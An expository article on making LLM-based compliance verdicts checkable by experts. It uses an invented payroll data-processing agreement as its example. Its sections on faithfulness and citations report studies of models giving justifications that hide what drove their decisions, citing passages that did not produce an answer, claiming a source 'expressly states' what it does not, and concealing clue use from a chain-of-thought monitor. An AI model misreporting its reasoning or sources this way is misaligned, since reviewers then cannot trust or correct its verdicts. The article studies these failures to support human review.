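# Showing automated compliance decisions so that experts can check them: criterion-by-criterion justifications and highlighted source evidence

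## What an automated compliance decision contains and who checks it

Automated compliance checking uses software to decide whether a document meets a set of rules. The document may be a contract, a privacy policy, a court filing or a medical record, and the rules may come from a law, a technical standard, a company policy or a clinical protocol. Many recent tools use a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, to read the document and write an answer in ordinary prose. An expert reviewer then accepts or overturns that answer.

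To help the reviewer, the tool can write a justification, a short text that gives reasons for its answer. It can instead show an evidence span, a passage or table copied from the document and offered as support for the answer, with an evidence link to its location in the original. Some tools do both.

### From a legal text to a verdict

A question like "does this contract comply with data protection law?" is too big for a lawyer or a program to answer all at once. They first have to break the law into criteria, which are requirements that can each be decided separately.

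Data-processing agreements are a good example. When one organisation (the controller) decides why and how to use personal data and hires another (the processor) to handle it, European law requires a binding contract between them. Article 28(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets this rule and lists eight things the contract must contain, lettered (a) to (h). Some of the eight combine several duties, and others only refer to other provisions. Point (c) refers to Article 32 on security, and point (d) refers to two other paragraphs of Article 28.

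In *NLP-based Automated Compliance Checking of Data Processing Agreements against GDPR* (2022), Amaral, Azeem and colleagues worked with lawyers from the firm Linklaters to turn these provisions into 45 requirements, each written as a "shall" sentence. They then split every requirement into its key elements. For point (a), the actor is the processor, the action is processing, the object is personal data, and the constraint is that the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions. Splitting requirements this way helps identify text that resembles a requirement without fully satisfying it. In one sentence of their worked example, the processor commits to written agreements with its sub-processors, the other firms it hires. The wording resembles the requirement to get the controller's written approval before engaging a sub-processor, but it is a different commitment and does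 not satisfy that requirement. In another sentence, the processor promises to help report data breaches but does not say whom to notify, so the sentence satisfies the requirement only in part.

Matching a clause to a criterion takes some legal judgement. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) gives an example from a human-labelled dataset. The requirement is that the processor help the controller consult the supervisory authority before risky processing. In the clause, the processor offers to help the controller fulfil any applicable data protection law, at the controller's expense. The annotators counted this as compliance, but a stricter lawyer might want the clause to spell out the specific duty.

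A compliance checker built on a language model sends the model text from the agreement, the list of criteria and instructions, and the model returns a verdict on each criterion: satisfied, not satisfied or unclear. Hassaniahari (2026), in *Enhancing Legal Compliance and Regulation Analysis with Large Language Models*, built a checker of this kind for data-processing agreements and had the model justify each decision, which older classifiers could not do. Those classifiers also mostly processed one sentence at a time, so they could miss necessary context. In Hassaniahari's example, a sentence beginning "These measures include specific access profiles, video surveillance" is about protecting buildings, but only the sentence before it makes that clear. Definitions and cross-references cause the same problem over longer distances. Giving the model whole paragraphs improved accuracy substantially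 in Hassaniahari's preliminary tests. Newer models can process an entire agreement at once, but they can still miss that one page changes the meaning of another.

### Why a person still signs

Experts need to check automated compliance decisions partly because the software makes mistakes. On 30 real agreements containing 750 violations, the program that Amaral and colleagues built found 618, missed 132 and raised 76 false alarms. That is an average of more than four missed violations per agreement. The program predates current language models, and a tool built today should do better, but it can't be expected to catch every violation.

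The other reason is that buying a compliance tool does not transfer the company's legal responsibility to the vendor. Article 24 of the GDPR requires the controller to ensure that processing follows the regulation and to be able to demonstrate it. If a supervisory authority asks why the company accepted an agreement, somebody at the company has to answer.

Checking automated decisions is hard because reviewers have limited time. Amaral and colleagues estimate that a person who knows the relevant articles intimately needs 30 minutes to review an agreement of about 200 sentences manually, while their program took about two and a half minutes. Rereading the whole agreement to check the program would save no time, and approving its decisions without reading any of the agreement would not check them, so a reviewer needs to read selected parts. By their figures, an analyst who looked only at the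 weakest matches, around 12 sentences per agreement, could raise overall accuracy by 6.4 percentage points. This works only when the program's errors are among its weak matches, which is not the case in the following example.

### An example agreement

In an invented example, Alder Clinics, a chain of medical practices, hires Tarn Payroll to pay its staff. Alder is the controller and Tarn is the processor. Their agreement has nine clauses and two annexes. Under clause 1.4, the annexes prevail where they conflict with the main text. Alder's data protection lawyer uses a tool to check the agreement against four duties from Article 28(3).

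| Duty | What the agreement contains | Correct verdict | Tool's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Act only on documented instructions | Clause 3 sets out the duty in full, including for transfers abroad | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| (g) Delete or return the data when the services end | Clause 8.2 promises this; Annex B lets Tarn keep payroll archives | Not satisfied | Satisfied |
| (d) Respect the conditions for engaging sub-processors | Nothing | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
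| (c) Take the security measures that Article 32 requires | Clause 6 promises appropriate measures; Annex A lists them | Open to judgement | Unclear |

The tool wrongly returned "satisfied" for the deletion criterion after matching it to clause 8.2, which reads: "When the services end, the Processor shall delete or return all Personal Data, as the Controller chooses, and destroy any copies." That clause meets the GDPR's requirement, but paragraph 4 of Annex B, in a schedule of storage periods, reads: "Payroll archives, including employee records, are kept for seven years after the services end for product development." The GDPR lets a processor keep copies only where Union or national law requires storage, and no such law is the reason for storage here. Because the annex prevails, the agreement fails the criterion.

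The security criterion is difficult in another way. Article 32 requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Annex A lists encrypted connections, staff passwords and a yearly penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in. No passage in the agreement can show whether these measures are enough for the salary and sick-leave records of a few hundred people.

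Suppose the tool offers justifications. The lawyer sees the four criteria in a column on the left, each with its verdict. Clicking the deletion criterion opens a paragraph on the right: "Satisfied. The agreement obliges the processor to delete or return all personal data at the controller's choice when the services end, and to destroy copies. This meets Article 28(3)(g)." The text is fluent and cites the right provision, and everything it says about clause 8.2 is true except the conclusion.

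The evidence-based version has the same column on the left but shows the agreement itself on the right. Clicking on the deletion criterion scrolls to clause 8.2 and highlights the sentence, without commentary. The highlighted sentence is the agreement's exact wording, but reading it alone is not enough to verify the verdict, meaning to find out whether it is correct. With either screen, the lawyer also has to read Annex B, and neither screen links to it.

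Overreliance means accepting a wrong verdict. If the lawyer accepts the tool's incorrect verdict on deletion, Alder signs an agreement that lets Tarn keep its employees' records for seven years. A lawyer can also overturn a correct verdict, which is called underreliance. For example, Clause 5 binds Tarn's "staff and contractors" to confidentiality. A lawyer who took that clause to cover sub-processors might change the tool's correct "not satisfied" to "satisfied", and Alder would sign an agreement with no rule on which sub-processors Tarn may use.

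The detection rate is the share of the tool's wrong verdicts that reviewers overturn. If 40 lawyers checked this agreement separately and 14 of them overturned the deletion verdict, the detection rate would be 35 per cent. This rate has to be reported with the share of right verdicts that the same reviewers overturned, because a lawyer who reversed every verdict would score 100 per cent. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a lawyer who accepted every verdict without checking would be right on two of the three clear-cut criteria here, and on nearly all of them with a better tool.

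### What the EU AI Act asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

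The article applies only to high-risk systems. These are, broadly, AI systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. A tool that checks job applicants against a list of requirements therefore counts as high-risk, while a tool like Alder's, which reads a company's supplier contracts, probably doesn't.

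As of December 2026, Article 14 has been enacted but does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" published in July, set the starting dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Most systems on the market before those dates stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

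Even once Article 14 applies, it does not oblige the provider to measure how often reviewers catch errors. Alder's lawyer could have a button for overturning verdicts and a notice about automation bias at the top of the screen, and still accept the deletion verdict. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

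### Where experts disagree with each other

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing which verdicts are wrong. The text of the agreement is enough to determine this for the deletion criterion, but it may not be for the security criterion. There is good evidence that experts can disagree widely on questions like the security one.

For *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems, each addressing one article of the AI Act. Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified attorneys, rated the excerpts, with three people rating each one. They scored the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and wrote down their reasons. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.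 Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Some of the disagreement arose because some raters were stricter than others. One rater leaned almost a full point strict and another 0.6 of a point lenient; excluding both raises alpha to 0.786. The rest depended on the subject matter. Disagreement was highest on Article 10, about the quality of training data, and Article 15, about accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Both articles rely on words like "appropriate", as Article 32 of the GDPR does. The widest single split was on the duty to manage risks for a credit-scoring system, where the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5.

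One excerpt illustrates such a disagreement. It describes a system that predicts traffic hazards and was trained mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35 per cent of the road network but supplied under 12 per cent of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17 per cent too low on average. The provider had documented the gap, corrected part of it and warned users about the rest. The experts scored compliance with Article 10 at 2, 3 and 3. All three noticed the unrepresentative data and agreed on the facts, but they differed on how much the provider had to do to comply. The expert who gave a 2 found the provider's excuses unreasonable but decided against a 1 because Article 10 has few clear-cut rules. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3, for much the same reasons as the experts.

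The same model came within one point of the median expert on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. It also had the highest weighted Cohen's kappa (0.863) of the ten models tested, all of them from 2025 or earlier. This measure of agreement allows for chance and penalises large gaps more than small ones. The model is probably close to expert level on most excerpts, but the median doesn't show where experts disagreed. In the credit-scoring case the median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would count as exactly right even though one expert in three saw a very low chance of compliance. The direction of the errors also matters. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the median expert on 54.2 per cent of the excerpts and below it on 1.7 per cent, and Alder's tool erred in the same direction on deletion.

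The figure of 0.651 calls for some caution because the excerpts were synthetic, not all the raters were practising lawyers, and no court had yet interpreted the AI Act. Some of the disagreement may fade as case law builds up. The GDPR is older, and its duty to follow documented instructions is fairly clear. The raters rarely used the option to mark an excerpt as difficult to score, which suggests that a tool's designer cannot count on reviewers to notice which criteria are contested. Two careful lawyers could read Tarn's list of security measures and reach opposite verdicts without either of them relying on the tool too much or too little.

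## What makes a verdict checkable

An explanation of a verdict can be clear, detailed and honest but still not help a lawyer check whether the verdict is right. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the answer. They developed this theory after reviewing experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Explanations in those experiments often made people trust the advice more, even when it was wrong.

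### The argument from verification

The theory covers only the situation in which a system makes a recommendation on a single case, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The goal is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

A person who has no way to check a recommendation can either accept it blindly and do exactly as well as the system, or ignore it and do as well as they would have done alone. To do better than both the system and themselves alone, they have to accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones.

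An explanation makes a verdict checkable if checking the explanation takes less work than solving the problem from scratch. Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The system answers whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and it explains a "yes" by drawing the path. A person can then follow the line to see whether it crosses a wall, and they have to search for a path themselves only if it does. The person and the system together can be more accurate than the person alone, even if the system is less accurate than the person.

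Fok and Weld argue that most explanations don't help a person verify the system's answer. They describe how the system reached it, usually by showing which features of the case carried the most weight. If the system makes a bad decision for a credible reason, the person can miss the error. The system can also make a good decision for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Some tasks allow no verification whatever the explanation. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that neither the person nor the system can see. Fok and Weld conclude that explanations will rarely produce complementary performance.

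They compare the drawn path to a certificate in the theory of computation. For NP-complete problems, finding a solution probably takes exponentially long, but checking a proposed solution is quick. One such problem asks whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The number of possible colourings grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking a finished colouring, which serves as the certificate, only requires looking at each connection once. Mazes are far easier for a computer, but for a person with a pencil the gap between finding and checking is similar.

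A drawn path can show that a maze has a solution, but it can't show that there is none. If the path crosses a wall, another may still exist. A path to one exit also proves very little if the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, although the person would still have to trust that each path is the shortest. An explanation need not be a complete proof, however. A line that covers nine-tenths of the route may save enough effort to be worth having.

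As evidence, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification and the team didn't achieve complementary performance. Most of these 21 used feature weights or highlighted words, on tasks such as lending, income prediction and spotting fake hotel reviews. The 21 also include the result closest to compliance work, on verifying kitchen policies. In five other results, the explanation allowed verification and the team achieved complementary performance. These came from a maze task, two question-answering tasks and two multiple-choice tasks with interactive explanations.

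The remaining three rows, marked with a star, cover review sentiment, logic questions and image classification. In these, teams given explanations that didn't allow verification beat both the person alone and the system alone. Teams that saw only the recommendation and a confidence score did too, so the explanations may have contributed nothing, and these rows aren't clear counterexamples.

The table fits the theory well, but it is not an independent test, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification when they already knew the results. They also describe verifiability as a matter of degree but record it as yes or no. They count a written rationale as verifiable for questions about Wikipedia but not for questions about long documents. This is plausible, but the table does not measure how hard either was to check.

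Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reject the theory in this form. They begin with an ideal decision-maker who extracts everything useful from a case. The system computes its explanation from the case and the recommendation, so the explanation contains nothing new for such a person. If *R* is the best expected score that some information allows, *X* the case, *Ŷ* the recommendation and *Z* the explanation, then

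*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

An explanation can help only because people have limits and overlook things. It can direct them to information in the case, even if it doesn't reveal the answer by itself.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments from Fok and Weld's table. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, highlighted words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Randomly chosen highlights also raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain had little to do with which words were highlighted. The 10-point gain doesn't contradict the table, which requires people with explanations to outperform both the system alone and people alone. In the sentiment experiment, no explanation changed accuracy by more than about two points, because the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already judge.

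For a contract reviewer, the two positions are more similar than they sound, because an explanation's usefulness depends on how much it reduces the work of checking. In the example agreement, a bare link to the paragraph on payroll archives in Annex B would have proved nothing, but the lawyer would have read that paragraph and caught the tool's error on deletion.

More accurate models don't necessarily reduce that work. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a measure called error verifiability. A rater judges whether a model's answer is correct, once from the answer alone and once with the model's justification. The researchers sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. They then average the rater's accuracy with the justification across the groups,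 weighting each group equally, so a rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as chance.

Across seven models and five sets of maths and knowledge questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because of their scores on wrong answers. In one small model, training it to write answers people prefer made its errors harder to spot. Before that training, language-model raters who had accepted a wrong answer caught the error 72 per cent of the time once they saw the justification; afterwards they caught it 60 per cent of the time. In a check with 19 students, accuracy was 83.6 per cent without justifications and 80.9 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance in a study this small.

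The theory also assumes that the person does the checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which explanations drew users' attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Users liked the explanations, but the number of recommendations they accepted did not change significantly. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the users' independent checking.

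### Influence highlights and evidence spans

Suppose Alder's tool marks clause 8.2 in yellow. The lawyer can't tell from the colour whether the mark is an evidence span or an influence highlight. An evidence span is offered as proof that the agreement meets the duty to delete data. An influence highlight shows the words that most affected the model's output, whether or not they prove anything.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to produce the statement. They were thinking mainly of the texts a model learned from. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the contributive idea to the document the model is reading. Their method repeatedly deletes random sets of sentences from the document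 and records how probable the model's original output remains each time. It then fits a simple equation in which each sentence raises or lowers that probability (on a log-odds scale) by a fixed amount, with most amounts set to zero. The sentences with the largest amounts are the ones that influenced the output. In one example, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

On Alder's agreement this method would probably mark clause 8.2, since the verdict depends on it. If the model had overlooked Annex B, deleting the relevant paragraph there would not change the verdict, so it would stay unmarked. Influence highlights are therefore a poor way to find what a model missed. They are more useful when the model has misread a passage. If the tool had taken "staff and contractors" in clause 5 for a rule on sub-processors, an influence highlight would show the lawyer the misread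 phrase, while a sound search for supporting passages would find none.

Fok and Weld give two examples that look alike on screen but differ in whether the highlighted text is enough to check the answer. In the first, the question is where Einstein was born, and a reader can confirm the answer, Ulm, from the highlighted words in a trusted article. In the second, the question is whether a film review is positive. The system highlights the enthusiastic opening and answers "positive", but the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. Clause 8.2 is also not enough on its own, because Annex B overrides it.

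The citations a language model writes may not prove its answer or show which text influenced it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from the model's sentence into a passage it hadn't cited, and ran the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the change it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman television episode. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, between 9 and 15 per cent of the citations moved to the altered passage, although the original source was still there. On a fourth set, drawn from web pages, 3 per cent did. Training that rewarded correct answers didn't reduce the problem. Larger models may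 do better.

A lawyer is more likely to catch this kind of error by opening the cited passage than by reading only the model's account of it. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, took real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs and changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations caught 37 to 61 per cent of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. Newer models are now available, but how the errors looked matters more than these rates. In about two-thirds of the misses by OpenAI's GPT-5 that Verma analysed, the model wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't on it. One of those pages was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. Anyone who looked at the page would have seen the mistake at once, but the model's rationale made it harder to suspect, so experts need the original passage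 in its original place to check a verdict.

### Four kinds of criteria

Some verdicts have no such passage, because of what the criterion asks for. Criteria fall into four kinds, and Alder's agreement has one of each.

| What the criterion asks | Example in Alder's agreement | What would count as a certificate | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something must be present | Acting only on documented instructions | Clause 3, compared with each element of the duty | Yes, for "satisfied" |
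| Something must be absent, or is missing | No rule on sub-processors | A complete reading that finds nothing | No short one, though a single passage can refute the claim |
| Several places must agree | Deleting or returning data | For a conflict, the conflicting passages together; for agreement, a complete reading | Yes for a conflict; no short one for agreement |
| A standard must be judged | "Appropriate" security | No passage; the text can settle only the underlying facts | No |

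A verdict that a duty is present is easy to check. The lawyer compares clause 3 with the actor, action, object and constraint in the duty and sees that they match. A tool can prove that a duty is present by quoting the clause that contains it, but quoting text can't prove that a duty is missing.

The tool's correct verdict of "not satisfied" for sub-processors depends on the claim that nothing in the agreement regulates them. No single passage can confirm that claim, though one contrary passage would refute it. Prohibitions raise the same problem. If Alder's own policy banned suppliers from using staff data for product development, one offending sentence would prove a breach, but confirming compliance would require reading the whole agreement. A tool can shorten the work by listing the closest passages, such as clause 5, for the lawyer to reject, but the list proves absence only if the search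 missed nothing.

Three short passages are enough to show that the tool's verdict on the deletion criterion is wrong, but only when read together: clause 8.2, paragraph 4 of Annex B, and clause 1.4, which gives the annexes precedence. A "satisfied" verdict would need much more evidence, because it would have to show that no other part of the agreement conflicts with clause 8.2.

Random spot checks can give partial assurance. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule has *J* requirements and violates at least one, a check chosen at random exposes a violation with a probability of at least 1/*J*. They prove that a reviewer can use such checks to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, whatever the model answers. To do this, the reviewer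 has to know how likely each check is to expose a fault and how often people get the checks wrong, and their simulations involved no people. Each extra check also gives a tired reviewer another chance to reject a true claim.

Random checks suit claims that would fail in many places if they were false, but they are a poor way to find a single fault. If one of 100 requirements is violated, it takes about 300 random draws, repeats included, to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Checking all 100 once takes fewer checks and is certain to find it. Alder's agreement has ten clauses and annexes besides clause 8, so a lawyer who read three of them at random would have only a 30 per cent chance of reading Annex B.

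No method of this sort works for the security criterion, because Annex A shows which security measures Tarn takes but not whether they are enough. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements that are definitely true or false. Fok and Weld make a similar distinction, borrowed from research on how groups solve problems. When a task has a demonstrably correct answer, one member who has it can convince the rest, but when a task calls for judgement, the group can only try to agree. A company can reduce the problem by writing more specific rules. If Alder's policy required two-step login for access to salary records, that part of the question would be whether the annex includes it, which a passage could settle.

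The tool got deletion wrong because it treated a criterion that depends on several parts of the agreement as if it only required a clause to be present. Other verdicts could be wrong in the same way. Because the annexes prevail, clause 3 meets the duty to follow documented instructions only if nothing in the annexes contradicts it. The lawyer can check for such contradictions by reading both annexes once with all the duties in mind, which takes much less time than a separate search for every criterion.

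### Whether faithfulness matters

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the model's output. Fok and Weld argue that for an isolated decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out the reasons afterwards, and those reasons can still be good enough for someone else to check. Conversely, the weights of a large statistical model are a perfectly faithful account of its decision, but no reviewer could use them to verify it. Zhang and colleagues agree and call their aim "verifiability without transparency". If Alder's tool had guessed "not satisfied" on deletion and only then found the three passages, the lawyer could have confirmed the verdict just as well.

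This is convincing for a single verdict with a certificate, but less so for a tool that processes thousands of documents, because a systematic fault may be invisible in each of them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one detail, counted how often the decision flipped in each direction, and checked whether the model cited the detail as a reason. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and an acceptable risk in the other, and mentioned religion in neither. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points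 more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped.

A loan officer who saw either application alone would have found the reasoning sensible, because the facts were correct and a careful person could have weighed them either way. Lending is like the security criterion in this respect, since the text establishes the facts but not the verdict. An unfaithful justification does little harm on a document where a clause proves the verdict, but without such a clause the reviewer has only the model's reasons to go on, and it matters a great deal whether those reasons produced the verdict. Fok and Weld's claim is therefore weakest for the criteria on which reviewers need the most help.

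Reviewers who are shown a model's chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer, can't assume that it shows how the model reached its verdict. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers using chain of thought also treat it as a way to interpret the model. That is valid only if the working affects the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written working, and unfaithful when the prompt also affects the answer by a shortcut that bypasses the working. Even if the working contains enough information to reach the answer, the model may not have used it.

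Reading a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which steps affected its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle et al., 2026) measured the importance of each step in solutions to maths problems by restarting the model from that point many times and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, the model wrote two very similar steps questioning whether it had made an error. One had no effect on the outcome, while the other raised the probability of the final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. Language models that tried to identify the important steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. The solutions came from small models, and the study doesn't establish whether larger ones write more revealing steps.

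METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) provides good evidence on the other side. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave models a clue to the answer of maths problems that were too hard for them, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. Some clues were so complicated that the model had to work through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. Even when models hid their use of a clue, another model that read the working could usually detect it. It recognised 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that didn't. METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

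These findings are consistent with the hidden preferences in the loan decisions. A model needs written working to decode a complicated clue, so the decoding shows up in its chain of thought, but a sentence about religion or a contract heading that reads "Deletion of Data" can sway it without any written working. Chain of thought is therefore likely to be most informative about long, difficult reasoning and least informative about simple cues. A justification that a tool writes after reaching its verdict gives even weaker grounds for confidence, since the verdict can't have depended on it.

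A buyer or auditor can test whether simple cues affect a tool's verdicts without trusting anything the model writes. Arcuschin and colleagues' method would also work for contracts. The tester would take a few hundred agreements, change only a detail that should not matter, such as the supplier's name, and compare the verdicts. If 40 verdicts changed from "not satisfied" to "satisfied" and only 12 changed the other way, the name would be affecting the tool's decisions, even if every justification cited the right clause.

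## Writing a justification for each criterion

A justification is easier to check when it addresses each condition separately. "The agreement meets Article 28(3)(g)" is hard to check as a single claim because that provision contains several conditions. A model that finds most of them can easily write as if it had found them all, as Alder's tool did on deletion.

### Splitting the rule and combining the answers

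Building such a justification takes four steps. Someone splits the rule into sub-requirements, each with a yes-or-no answer, and then writes a test for each one that says what text would count as a yes. The model applies each test to the document. Finally, a fixed rule, not the model, combines the answers into a verdict. For deletion, the result could look like this:

| Sub-requirement | Test | Answer |
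|---|---|---|
| The processor deletes or returns all personal data | Does a clause oblige it to? | Yes, clause 8.2 |
| The controller chooses which | Does the clause give the controller the choice? | Yes, clause 8.2 |
| This happens when the services end | Does the clause say so? | Yes, clause 8.2 |
| The processor deletes existing copies | Does the clause cover copies? | Yes, clause 8.2 |
| The processor keeps data only where the law requires storage | Is the agreement free of any other permission to keep data? | No, Annex B, paragraph 4 |

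The agreement has to meet all five requirements, so the verdict is "not satisfied". The tool's original justification covered only the first four. Listing the fifth doesn't guarantee that the model will find Annex B, but the lawyer will know to check that requirement.

Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, automated all four steps. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 translate each provision of a law into a short program that states when the provision applies, what compliance requires and how it affects other provisions, for example by creating an exception. A model then scored the program on five points, including whether every question was concrete enough to answer yes or no, and sent it back for correction up to ten times. For each new case, the system split every question into four: who had to act, what they had to do, when and where. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each one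 "true", "false" or "none" (if the record didn't contain the answer), and the program computed the result from those answers.

In one Korean case, a separate question about timing changed the result. A public agency outsourced work on 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. Korean law requires such details to be available at any time. A language model that assessed the case in one step noted the publication and found compliance. The version that split the assessment into separate questions, including whether the agency had disclosed the details in June 2020, found a violation.

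On 406 decisions by Korea's privacy regulator, the system reached an F1 score of 55.3, against 29.4 when the same small model answered directly. F1 combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the system reports, and 100 is perfect. The advantage over stronger models was much smaller. The system was right on 92.0 per cent of a set of telemarketing cases, against 90.7 per cent for GPT-5 alone. With a strong model, the main benefit of splitting a decision into conditions may be that a reviewer can see which one failed, but Kim and colleagues did not test the system with reviewers.

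A bad split produces wrong verdicts even when the model reads well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their checks show only that a program is well formed, not that it preserves the meaning of the law. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026), which describes a system for checking images against safety rules, has a second model review each split. The second model looks for an "and" that should be an "or", confusion of "some" with "all", missing exceptions, and questions that nobody could answer from the image. A lawyer should also review the split, since this is needed only once for each law and every later verdict depends on it.

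The rule for combining the answers needs the same care. In *ContextLens* (2026), the model answers individual items without judging overall compliance, and separate code then counts a group of GDPR rules as satisfied only if the answers show no violation of any of them. Missing information is difficult to handle because the right default depends on the task. Kim and colleagues' system doesn't count a missing fact as a violation, because the accuser has the burden of proof. A contract checker usually needs the opposite default. The GDPR requires Alder's agreement to regulate sub-processors, so the agreement fails if it doesn't mention them.

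### How errors add up

More sub-requirements mean more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a criterion has twelve, and the model answers each one correctly 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve answers are right is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69.

To raise that to 95 per cent, the model would have to be right on each sub-requirement about 99.6 per cent of the time.

How often the verdict is wrong depends on the rule for combining the sub-requirement results. If an agreement must meet all twelve sub-requirements to pass, one mistake is enough to fail a compliant agreement, so the tool would wrongly fail 31 per cent of them. It would pass an agreement with exactly one breach only if it missed that breach and got the other eleven sub-requirements right, which has a probability of 0.03 × 0.97¹¹, or about 2 per cent.

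Exceptions reverse the pattern, because one is enough to excuse a breach. If a rule had twelve possible exceptions and none applied, the same model would wrongly find at least one 31 per cent of the time. A tool that rarely misses a breach, even when there are many duties to check, can therefore still wrongly excuse many breaches if the rule has a long list of exceptions.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that never received Annex B will get every sub-requirement that depends on it wrong. With 97 per cent accuracy on each of twelve sub-requirements, the chance of getting all twelve right is between 64 per cent, if no two errors occur in the same agreement, and 97 per cent, if errors always occur together. A vendor's accuracy figure for single questions is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of whole verdicts, and a buyer should ask for both figures.

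A few "unclear" answers on sub-requirements can also make many overall verdicts unclear. A sensible rule for combining the answers on a duty returns "not satisfied" if any sub-requirement fails, "satisfied" if all pass, and "unclear" otherwise. If the model returned "unclear" for 5 per cent of the sub-requirements at random, the verdict on a twelve-part criterion would be "unclear" for 46 per cent of otherwise compliant agreements. The reviewer can deal with these quickly only if the tool shows which sub-requirement was unclear.

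### What a checkable justification contains

A prompt in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model to explain, for each part of a requirement, whether the document fully meets it, and to give the relevant line numbers. These explanations and line numbers are much of what a reviewer needs. The model then answers "yes", "no", "unclear" if it lacks the context to decide, or "not applicable" if the requirement doesn't concern the document.

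A complete justification also quotes the rule, because a reviewer can't spot a misread rule from a summary of it. It then gives the finding, with a link to the passage, and the inferential step, which is the reason why the finding meets or fails the rule. Models often leave out this last part by repeating the rule's wording as a conclusion. On the security criterion, a bad justification could read:

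> Satisfied. Tarn maintains robust, industry-standard security, including strong encryption, strict access controls and regular testing. These measures are appropriate to the risk, as Article 32 requires.

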